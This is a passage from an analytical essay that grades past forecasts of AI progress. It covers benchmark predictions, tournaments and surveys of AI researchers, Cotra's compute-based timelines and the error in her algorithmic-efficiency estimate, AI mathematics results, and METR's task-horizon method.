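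In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023, which he graded in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The best MATH score, 69.6%, was slightly below his median forecast, and the MMLU result was moderately above his median for that benchmark. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did, while Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU for the second year running. Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself about equal at the top, followed by the AI specialists in the 2022 tournament, then its superforecasters, then Hypermind. He judged the two tournament groups against newer Metaculus forecasts instead of actual scores because their questions were about 2024 and 2030.

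The platform whose AGI date had moved so far in 2022 also had the best forecasts for the following year. This is weak evidence in favour of the shortening, because the people who answer a question about MMLU may not be the same people who answer one about AGI, and two benchmarks are a very small sample.

Steinhardt also checked whether he had been right for the right reasons. He had expected MMLU scores to rise mainly because models would get bigger, and they did. But he had forgotten that developers usually also train bigger models on more data, which raises scores further.

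### The tournament's forecasts

The 2022 tournament offers a cleaner comparison because superforecasters and AI specialists answered the same questions under the same rules. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long passages.

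| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI specialists | Specialists' figure ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated AI every time, the superforecasters by more. Their estimate for the Olympiad was well below even the 8% ceiling Paul Christiano had set in his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano wrote before PaLM, whereas the superforecasters could revise their forecasts until four months after Minerva.

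The four outcomes clearly weren't independent. All of them depended on language models improving quickly, so a forecaster who misjudged that would go wrong on every question. Multiplying the ratios in the last column, which favors the specialists by about 65 to 1, therefore overstates the evidence. The combined ratio is probably much closer to that of a single question, somewhere between 2 and 4. That is still a decent reason to give the specialists' median of 2046 for "advanced AI" more weight than the superforecasters' 2060.

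The same forecasters expected too much of climate technology, so their low numbers for AI don't seem to come from general caution about technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes, and the specialists' was 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. Across all 38 questions in the tournament, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, so the superforecasters' weakness on AI did not extend to the rest of the questions.

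Two findings from the Forecasting Research Institute should limit how much anyone infers from these results. Individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change, though many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suit such formulas. There was also no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-run questions and their views on long-run catastrophic risk. Those views concern danger rather than dates, but the lack of correlation is still a reason not to assume that people who forecast MMLU scores accurately will also be right about 2040.

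The tournament's next batch of questions can be scored in 2030. In one of them, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, while the AI specialists gave 9%.

### Milestones in the researcher surveys

In 2016 and again in 2022, AI Impacts asked AI researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. Alexander graded both lists in 2023. The 2016 researchers did well. Six milestones came earlier than the median forecast and six came later, and only one result, AI's failure to beat people at the video game *Angry Birds*, fell outside their 90% interval.

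The 2022 list looks much worse by comparison, with nine milestones early and none late. This is partly because the earliest median date on the list was 2024, so any milestone reached by 2023 had to count as early and none could yet be late. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon, which is better evidence that their forecasts were too late. If those 10% figures had been accurate, only about three of the 32 milestones should have arrived that early.

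Some of the eight reflect how closely the researchers were following AI more than how well they could predict it. They expected AI to play poker well enough to win the World Series in 2027, though a program had beaten a champion in 2019. But the judges thought ChatGPT reached five milestones about three months after the survey closed, and the researchers had expected those to take four to ten years. Alexander suspects that many respondents have a number of years that feels right for a hard problem and give it whenever they are asked. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical milestone date moved back by three years.

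Two mathematical milestones moved sharply in the opposite direction:

| Milestone | Median in 2016 | Median in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Prove new theorems of the difficulty that top mathematics journals publish | 2066 | 2037 |
| Match the best competitors in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 |

AI researchers shortened some of their timelines in 2022, by 29 and 24 years, but their combined date for high-level machine intelligence hardly changed. They evidently didn't think faster progress in mathematics meant faster progress in everything.

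### Forecasts made since late 2024

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of predictions with the results. He concluded that forecasters had mostly not over-corrected, even though they had seen several years of surprises by 2025. Todd writes about AI and had argued in March 2025 for a significant chance of AGI by 2030.

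Many of the forecasts come from LEAP, a Forecasting Research Institute panel that surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and strong forecasters every month (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Todd joined the panel in August 2025. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. His forecasts for both benchmarks were higher than most of the panel's.

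Todd gives two reasons for being so far off. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he assumed a pace between the old and new ones, but the new pace continued. He had also thought about progress in percentage points instead of proportional growth. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so the same progress from 10% would bring a score to 20%, not the 12% he had pictured. Scores can't keep doubling as they near 100%, but by then models already answer most of the test correctly.

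In Todd's ranking, superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, and only the leaders of AI companies generally overestimated it. He suggests that when these leaders say something will happen in six months, readers should expect it in six to eighteen. AI Forecast Ledger is harsher and marks two predictions as plain misses: Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Both assessments can be right, because someone whose prediction comes true nine months late got the date wrong but may have had a much better sense of the pace than someone who expected the same thing in 2035.

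Todd chose which forecasts to score, and his conclusion fits his earlier argument for short timelines. His errors are easy to check, though, and two of his five formal forecasts missed, both by predicting progress that was too slow. He also scored forecasts of task horizons, revenue and adoption, which raise different measurement problems.

A few results fell short of forecasts. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real faults in software projects. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey of 421 people between November 2024 and January 2025, during a debate about whether AI progress had stalled. The respondents expected a best score of 88% by the end of 2025, but the best model scored 81%.

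*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed forecast that predicted faster progress than occurred. In its scenario, AI takes over all coding at the leading company early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent, far beyond human ability, by the end of that year. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year when they published the scenario in April 2025, but their median dates were later.

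In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario with events up to the beginning of 2026. They estimated how fast each quantity had progressed relative to the scenario. The overall pace was about 65%, so a year of progress in the scenario took about a year and a half in reality. By July 2026, with more data, they had raised the estimate to about 75%. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was again clearly too high, at 85% for mid-2025 compared with an actual score of 74.5%. They judged that most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule, including that coding agents would begin to behave like employees and that few people would use consumer agents.

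The grading depends a good deal on judgment. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have raised the February figure from about 65% to 75%, though Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the lower one. An August update, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), gives a range of 70–90% but leaves out older predictions, including those for benchmarks in mid-2025. Some of the improvement may come from excluding an early forecast that was wrong. The same update reports that a section on China did badly, since the Chinese government does not appear to have merged its AI companies into one national project, and that the scenario's biggest numerical error was in its forecast of public attention to AI.

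Even so, a forecast that is a third too fast can still be closer than most. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that if progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or about a year later after allowing for slower growth in computing power. That extrapolation assumes that the scenario's later, stranger stages, which nobody has tested, will go as its early ones did.

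Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021, when Metaculus users still expected weakly general AI in the 2040s. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a reader who missed the date could mistake it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" history of the next four years. This is a friendly review, since Astral Codex Ten is Alexander's blog and he helped write *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, but it is still some evidence that someone could foresee the pace of AI progress before 2022.

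### Mathematics

Forecasters were furthest off about mathematics. In December 2024 AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers again, with 1,580 respondents (*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*). The survey asked when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The median answer, as Todd reports it, was about 2054. In November 2026, less than two years after the survey, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved one of the Millennium problems, the Riemann hypothesis, with the company's model Claude.

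Almost nobody else predicted this result. Todd had put the probability of such a result by December 2027 at 7%. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, did predict that AI would soon do mathematics at this level, but Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". A month later, *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025), a guide to using AI in research, described the resolution of major conjectures by AI as "a distant prospect".

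AI reached the older milestone, proving a theorem fit for a top journal, in the spring of 2026, when it disproved the unit distance conjecture. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), one mathematician said they would have recommended the paper "without any hesitation" to the *Annals of Mathematics*, among the most selective journals in the field, and that no earlier AI proof had come close. The result came forty years before researchers' median forecast from 2016 and eleven years before the one from 2022, so the forecast was still too late after being shortened by 29 years.

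AI has helped produce many proofs besides the one spectacular example, which makes luck a less likely explanation. In *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands*, Brune and van Erven (2026) list two Navier–Stokes problems, the Riemann hypothesis and the unit distance conjecture as long-standing questions that mathematicians have resolved with substantial help from AI. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) counted 717 named open problems in papers whose authors had made serious use of AI. Of these, 103 were still open and 93 had only a partial solution, which leaves about 520. That total overstates the achievement because it includes newly posed questions as well as old conjectures. But it also includes a 1964 problem in functional analysis, and the count dates from August, before the most famous results.

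In First Proof (2026), a more controlled test, mathematicians set research problems whose solutions they have not yet published. In October, five AI systems had 24 hours to solve ten problems without human help, and thirty experts graded the anonymous answers. GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven for $36. ProofCouncil, a system that runs Astra many times, solved nine for $1,888. The only entrant built on a freely downloadable model solved none. Reviewers also found the writing poor, and judged the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten answers.

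These problems all had known solutions of at most twelve pages, which is an important limit. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) asserts that AI can now solve a typical well-defined research problem 90% of the time. But the same paper includes a harder tally, of 49 open problems that Epoch AI had collected, and there the success rate is about one in five:

| How important a solution would be | Solved | Posed |
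|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | 6 | 22 |
| Solid result | 2 | 18 |
| Major advance | 1 | 6 |
| Breakthrough | 1 | 3 |

AI solved five of the ten alone, and people working with AI solved the other five. Most of the problems that mathematicians picked out as worth solving are therefore still open. With FrontierMath's original questions nearly used up, Epoch AI has moved on to unsolved ones. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Burnham, 2026) presents a new test of 68 significant problems that were open in August 2026.

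None of this makes the forecasts accurate. The researchers were asked only when AI would solve one famous problem, not when it would finish off mathematics. A sceptic could fairly read the question as requiring an unaided solution, and object that Alpöge guided the work on the Riemann hypothesis. That reading might reduce the forecast's twenty-eight-year error by a year or two.

### From test scores to AGI

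Nearly all the tests that AI passed earlier than forecast consist of self-contained text questions with answers that are easy to check, and developers can train directly for such questions. Tasks on which AI progressed more slowly than forecast tend to lack those features. Image classifiers resisted deliberate tampering less well than forecast, and when Alexander graded the 2016 survey, the overdue items included folding laundry and playing *StarCraft*. The benchmark evidence therefore favors the kinds of task that AI is likely to manage, although MATH and FrontierMath used problems that were far too hard for the models of the day.

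A high benchmark score may mean less than forecasters assumed, but FrontierMath was a good guide to real mathematical discovery. Scores rose steeply and solutions to open problems followed within months, so the gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making real discoveries turned out to be narrow. Todd had expected a wide gap, which is partly why he gave a Millennium-type result only a 7% chance. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) argues that, without a theory of what these systems can do, benchmarks correlated with real mathematics are the best indicator available, but that First Proof hasn't been running long enough to extrapolate from.

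Real mathematics is only one kind of work, and proof is only part of it. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) argues that proving theorems was never the main purpose of mathematics, and that theorems only validate discoveries. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, agree that language models can now produce a decent result within an hour, and expect mathematicians to spend more effort on understanding and explaining. If so, the forecasts did not cover much of even a mathematician's job.

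Striking misses may also get more attention than dull ones. An early study of resolved Metaculus questions about AI, from before the 2022 revisions, found no general tendency to underestimate progress. On the 16 questions with numerical answers, progress was faster than forecast on eight and slower on eight. Of 41 questions about whether some development would happen by a deadline, forecasters expected about 17 to come true, and 11 did. Many of those questions were about minor matters, and some of the developments didn't happen because nobody had tried. Still, the study is evidence against the idea that AI forecasters have always underestimated progress. The main problem with the numerical forecasts was overconfidence, since 14 of the 16 answers fell outside the middle half of the forecast distribution.

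The later record leans much more clearly to one side, at least for reasoning in text. What it implies for AGI depends on why the forecasters thought these tasks were hard. Researchers are poor judges of difficulty. In the 2022 survey, Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which they expected milestones to be reached and the actual order. Someone who expected AI to solve a Millennium problem in the 2050s, at about the same time as machines could do every job, must now conclude either that such machines are much closer than they thought or that great mathematics requires less general intelligence than it seemed to. The second conclusion would explain why a model can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis before any robot has built the Metaculus question's model car, but it does less to explain why AI also succeeded early at reading comprehension, exams and programming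 problems.

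## Whether the reasons given in 2022 held up, from ChatGPT to reasoning models

Benchmarks and milestones mostly support the people who shortened their timelines in 2022, but those people may have been right for the wrong reasons. Checking this requires reasons written down at the time, and most Metaculus users left a sentence or two at best. Cotra, who moved her median for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040, published a full list of her reasons in August 2022, in rough order of importance, and included the considerations that had pushed her towards longer timelines.

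### Cotra's reasons

Her biggest change was to lower the bar for transformative AI. When she wrote the 2020 report, she pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, including scientific research. By 2022 she thought that automating most of the work of AI research would be enough. If the field is ten years of human effort away from building an AI scientist, and researchers first build an AI that speeds up their work tenfold, the remaining ten years of work would take one. Automating one field should also be easier than automating all of them, so the first transformative model could be smaller and cheaper to train.

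Cotra also came to think that developers could train such a model on short tasks. In her report, she had to assume how long a model works on a typical training example before anyone can tell whether it did well, because longer examples use more computing. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback about once a second, measured by how long a person would take to read the text. A model learning how to master new kinds of mathematics or difficult video games might need hours or days for each example. Cotra had expected transformative AI to need a good deal of this slow training, because it would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do.

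In 2022 she had still seen little evidence of a way to train that ability without a lot of compute, but she now doubted that AI research required it. Programmers have published vast amounts of code, and most of the thinking behind a program is visible in the program itself. She therefore gave real weight to the possibility that a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a human brain would be enough.

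Her other reasons mattered less. She expected profits from AI to attract more spending and research than her model had assumed. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had continued to progress for two more years without stalling. Benchmark scores had risen faster than forecasters expected. She had also underestimated how much computing a dollar could buy in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten, though at the growth rates in her model, correcting this shortened her timeline by less than two years.

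Cotra's reasons for later dates included the extra training data that Chinchilla implied models would need, and the shortage of good products. She was somewhat surprised that companies had not used language models to build more products that people valued beyond the novelty, such as assistants that write emails or do simple shopping, and coding tools that excited people more than OpenAI's Codex did. She judged these reasons much weaker than the ones for shortening her timelines.

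Cotra attributed most of her revision to thinking and talking with people rather than to events, so later developments test her arguments more than her reaction to PaLM or Gato. She also acknowledged pressures on her judgment in both directions. A large revision would make her earlier report look worse, which tempted her to move too little. But most of her social circle already expected AI soon, and for two years she had heard constant complaints that her timeline was too long and hardly any that it was too short.

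### ChatGPT and GPT-4

ChatGPT's success resolved Cotra's worry about products in less than four months. OpenAI built ChatGPT by tuning a model from its existing GPT-3.5 series for conversation, and let the public use it for free. It could do little that developers could not already get from OpenAI's paid service, so its success was evidence of demand and of the value of a convenient interface. One reader of Cotra's update had suggested that large companies were holding language models back because they feared embarrassing output, not because the models lacked uses. The rush of rival chatbots in 2023 fits that explanation well. ChatGPT also started the feedback loop that Cotra had just added to her thinking, in which profitable products lead to more investment.

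GPT-4, released in March 2023, was better evidence about ability. OpenAI has since published its models' log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, which measures how well they predict text before any further training (lower is better). It fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). One larger training run had improved results on the SAT, pronoun puzzles, programming and law, although nobody had designed it for any of these in particular. OpenAI had also predicted part of GPT-4's performance from experiments that used no more than a thousandth of the computing.

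This supported Cotra's premise that deep learning would keep improving with scale, and the Metaculus user's claim that the known trends would continue. It was a weaker reason to shorten timelines further for anyone who already believed in those trends. A year after GPT-4, one LessWrong user was lengthening theirs again. They argued that GPT-4 had performed about as the scaling laws implied, but that computing and data were the only important drivers of progress and both would run short soon afterwards.

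Readers of Cotra's update had raised the data problem too. One cited an estimate that about 3.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of public text were available for training, while the median transformative model in Cotra's report needed 22 trillion data points. Another replied that researchers had barely begun to look for ways around the limit, and that it would be surprising if the limit still seemed important in 2025.

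### The slowdown of late 2024

The limit still seemed important at the end of 2024. That November, several news outlets reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. Pretraining is the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In December, Sutskever said at a conference that the supply of data had peaked because there is only one internet.

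OpenAI's figures largely support those reports. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Its loss was about 0.876, according to the Japanese news site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Two years of work after GPT-4 had lowered the loss by a little over 0.03, less than half the drop between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra and Denain fitted a line with one bend to OpenAI's figures, leaving out an internal model, and found that the loss fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026.

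If the case for shorter timelines had depended entirely on larger pretraining runs, it would have looked rather poor by that winter.

### Reasoning models

OpenAI had released a preview of o1 two months before the reports about Orion. To make a reasoning model like o1, a developer starts with an ordinary language model and gives it problems whose answers software can check, such as math questions with known answers or programming tasks with tests. The model writes out long attempts, and reinforcement learning makes the kind of reasoning in the successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to write or grade the reasoning by hand. The finished model also works for longer before it answers, so part of the improvement comes from using more computation for each answer.

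The best evidence of how much this added comes from models with similar pretraining loss. In Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer objects that loss does not register the effects of reinforcement learning at all. The examples that oaoage takes from that article set OpenAI's losses beside an index of overall capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
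|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |

Better pretraining raised GPT-4.5's score ten points above GPT-4o's. o1 scored more than fifteen points above GPT-4o with no improvement in loss, and o3 soon scored even higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 with nearly the same loss.

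In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model whose weights anyone could download, and published an account of its training. In one experiment, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to its pretrained model and rewarded only correct answers and the right format. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 71%. This made it hard to dismiss o1 as a trick that depended on OpenAI's secrets.

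The famous results of early 2022 had not demonstrated any of this, since Chinchilla and PaLM were about model size and data. One hint came from Minerva, which scored 50.3% on the MATH benchmark by generating many answers to each problem and choosing the most common, compared with 33.6% from a single attempt. Extra computing at the time of use clearly helped in 2022, but few people based a forecast on it.

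Reasoning models also suggest that Cotra was right to guess that training on short tasks would achieve a lot. A contest problem takes a person minutes or hours, which is longer than reading a word but much shorter than a research project. Training on such problems was enough to produce models that do useful research in mathematics and write most of the code at leading AI companies. Cotra may even have been too cautious about models' ability to learn new skills. In 2022 she wrote that a model trained on various video games would provide real evidence of that ability if it could play an unfamiliar game decently after a few hours. GPT-6 Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 come close to this.

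For most of 2025, it was unclear whether reinforcement learning would keep improving models. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) observed that companies had greatly increased their use of it without a very large jump in ability, and that the year's faster progress might reflect a one-time gain when o3 appeared. Some critics argued that most of the benefit came from letting models think for longer, which makes every answer more expensive. Because pretraining also seemed to have stalled, they expected slower progress and a later arrival of AGI.

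Pretraining then recovered, beginning in February 2026 according to Cotra and Denain. OpenAI's loss has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast as before. It is now below 0.8, and according to overfeed.news's summary, a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce OpenAI's groundbreaking mathematical results. Raschka (2026) concludes that *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. OpenAI measured the loss on code from its own codebase, so the figures may exaggerate progress on other kinds of text, but it would be hard to explain a sevenfold change that way.

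OpenAI and Anthropic differ over which kind of training is responsible for the gains. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that other methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. Kaplan, at Anthropic, stresses what loss doesn't capture. The scores for GPT-4o and o1 fit both views, because reinforcement learning may have drawn out an ability the model already had from pretraining. Either way, a model with GPT-4o's loss could do much more than people who looked only at pretraining would have expected.

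### The number that Cotra's report got wrong

The most serious error in the 2020 report concerned algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that let developers train an equally capable model with less compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* illustrates this with a curve of capability against training compute. A new method, such as a better way to filter training data, shifts the curve to the left, so developers can also reach a higher capability with the same compute.

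Cotra's model combines the two sources of growth by multiplication:

effective compute = physical compute × efficiency

A company that doubles both its computing and its efficiency has four times the effective compute. Her date depends on when somebody can afford enough of it for a transformative model.

Cotra based the efficiency term mainly on a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower halving time of about two and a half years, because researchers could not aim directly at transformative AI as they can at a well-defined image benchmark. She wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

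Later estimates are far higher. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho and colleagues, found a gain of about threefold a year. Another paper led by Ho, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), places models and benchmarks on a single scale and separates the effect of better software from that of more computing. Epoch AI's article on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives the result as about sixfold a year. Over four years, the assumption in Cotra's report and the sixfold estimate come to:

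2^(4/2.5) ≈ 3

6^4 = 1,296

After four years, a training run of the same physical size would therefore be equivalent to three of the original runs under Cotra's assumption and about 1,300 under the newer estimate, which is roughly 430 times as many.

| Source of the rate | Gain in one year | Gain in four years |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's 2020 report | 1.3 times | 3 times |
| Hernandez and Brown, unadjusted | 1.7 times | 8 times |
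| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 times | 81 times |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 times | 1,296 times |

In his February 2026 review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander uses the threefold annual rate for efficiency gains and finds that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra had expected 3.6-fold. Her forecasts of spending and of the price of computing were close. He estimates that AGI in her model needs about a trillion times as much effective compute as GPT-3. At a constant 3.6-fold a year, reaching that level takes until about 2042, and at 10.7-fold until about 2032. With sixfold efficiency gains and the same growth in physical compute, it takes until 2029. These dates are only illustrations because they assume constant growth, whereas spending in Cotra's model eventually slows, which is why its median was nearer 2050.

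A more careful recalculation gives a similar answer. In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model to include AI that speeds up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. John Crox later put measured growth rates into Davidson's version and got 2030.

The efficiency figures are less reliable than their precision suggests. The threefold rate covers pretraining from 2012 to 2023, while the sixfold rate compares finished models, which includes gains from reinforcement learning. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gets 16- to 60-fold by tracking the model that reached each level of capability with the least training compute. That estimate includes developers catching up with a rival, which is generally easier than reaching a capability first.

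Multiplying physical compute by algorithmic efficiency may also be the wrong way to combine them. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that many past improvements saved more at larger scale, so efficiency was not independent of physical compute. The main example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* is the transformer, the design behind today's models, which replaced older language networks. The same essay describes Chinchilla as correcting a mistake in how developers balanced model size and data. Cotra had treated Chinchilla as a reason for a later date, but it was also one of the efficiency gains that her model had underestimated.

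Kaplan's article suggests that the error was even larger. It reports that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that this total includes reinforcement learning. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations in 2020, so a model just under 10^26 used about 300 times as many, or growth of about 2.6-fold a year. That is close to the growth in physical computation that Cotra had assumed. Anthropic's largest models may well have used more.

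Kaplan adds that outsiders have usually overestimated the computing behind Claude models. If they have made the same mistake about other recent models, they have credited computing with some progress that came from better methods, and even the sixfold estimate could be low. This is hard to reconcile with Alexander's remark that improvement since 2020 "really has come from compute", though the two are partly compatible because researchers need a great deal of computing to find and test new methods. Kaplan still calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

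That dependence also weakens the first reason on Cotra's list. One reader objected in 2022 that computing limits AI research more than human labour does, so automating the labour might not speed up the field many times over. AI now does a growing share of the research at leading companies, but the objection holds as long as experiments have to wait for chips.

Alexander concludes that one badly estimated number can ruin an otherwise sound forecast. Cotra's report gave AGI less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as forecasters now typically expect. It was overconfident partly because it used single values for quantities like the efficiency rate, as Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had already pointed out. Hobbhahn also guessed correctly that algorithmic progress would be faster than Cotra assumed, though he had two more years of data.

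Some readers of the review suggested, less charitably, that social pressure had decided Cotra's answer in advance. In their view, if she had used a higher efficiency rate in 2020, she might have adjusted something else to keep the date respectable, and her 2022 revision followed a change of mood around her. This is difficult to rule out. But Cotra had only one recent study of efficiency to work from, and even if she had used its rate unadjusted, her forecast would still have been much too late.

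Her 2022 revision did not correct the error either. It moved her date in the right direction, but her main reasons for the change did not include the main reason the date was wrong, which was that methods had been improving faster than she had assumed. A reader asked her about this and mentioned newer data suggesting that efficiency doubled every year.

### Luck or foresight

The people who shortened their timelines were arguably lucky. The excitement in 2022 was about scale, but by 2024 larger pretraining runs were bringing modest returns, and progress sped up because of a different method.

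The timing of the speed-up gives a rough idea of how much reasoning models mattered. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capability index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models were about to arrive. By November 2025, the faster pace had added about 17 months of progress at the old rate. Even if reasoning models caused all of it, 17 months is much less than the ten years Cotra took off her median. Progress might have slowed without them, so their contribution could be larger. Still, GPT-4.5 scored ten points higher than GPT-4o, released nine months earlier, without being a reasoning model.

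The argument for crediting forecasters with foresight is that they could reasonably expect some new method without knowing which one. Yudkowsky had made a similar argument against Cotra's 2020 report. He argued that if deep learning paid off quickly, AGI would come before the 2050s, and if it did not, researchers would probably find a new approach before then. Alexander judges that deep learning paid off quickly. He does not think reasoning models were a big enough break to count as the new approach.

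Cotra had been more specific. Her scenario of a scaled-up language model allowed for reinforcement learning after the main training run, if it needed far less data than that run, and she thought the scenario would most likely take this form. She also expected transformative AI to look something like AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which added search to its neural networks. Someone who held these views in August 2022 had no reason to be astonished by o1, although Cotra had not predicted it.

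Expecting "some method" to appear can justify almost any forecast, so it deserves credit only if the forecaster also says how fast new methods will come, which evidence can then disprove. Cotra gave a rate, and it was too low, because new methods added far more than she had allowed for. Luck is a poor explanation of her success, since she expected the right kind of progress but underestimated how much there would be.

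Anyone who thought in 2022 that scale alone would be enough was probably more lucky than justified. The recovery of pretraining has helped their case a little, but that recovery seems to owe more to research than to money. Overfeed.news reports that Pachocki attributes the recent gains to fundamental advances in pretraining. Most of the year's Claude models also needed fairly modest amounts of computing.

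## Measurements of how long a task AI agents can finish

Benchmark scores are hard to convert into amounts of work. A model that goes from 70% to 80% on a programming test has improved, but the score doesn't show whether it could take over an afternoon's work or a month's. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, therefore measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Its main figure, the task horizon, is the task length at which an agent succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%.

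Around the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, the best models had a 50% chance of finishing a software task that takes a person about 30 seconds. Four years later, the best public models have the same chance on tasks that take a person close to a full working week. METR first published this measure, the 50% time horizon, in March 2025, so there are no 2022 forecasts of it to check. It is useful as a continuous record of how fast agents improved after forecasters shortened their timelines.

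### How METR turns human hours into a horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170 automatically scored tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Of these, 66 are single steps that take a developer 1 to 30 seconds, 97 take between a minute and 30 hours, and 7 are machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each. One three-second task is to pick out the shell script from four file names. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster.

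METR then hires people with about five years' relevant experience and times them. Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. They defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, an average that limits the influence of one very slow person. People succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks, and the failures don't count towards the length. The researchers had no timings for 21 tasks, so they estimated those lengths themselves.

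Next, each agent, which is a language model plus software that lets it run commands and see the results, attempts each task about eight times. Each run counts as a success or a failure. For tasks with a continuous score, the threshold for success is roughly the score a competent person achieves.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0% and 100%, to the agent's results:

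P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

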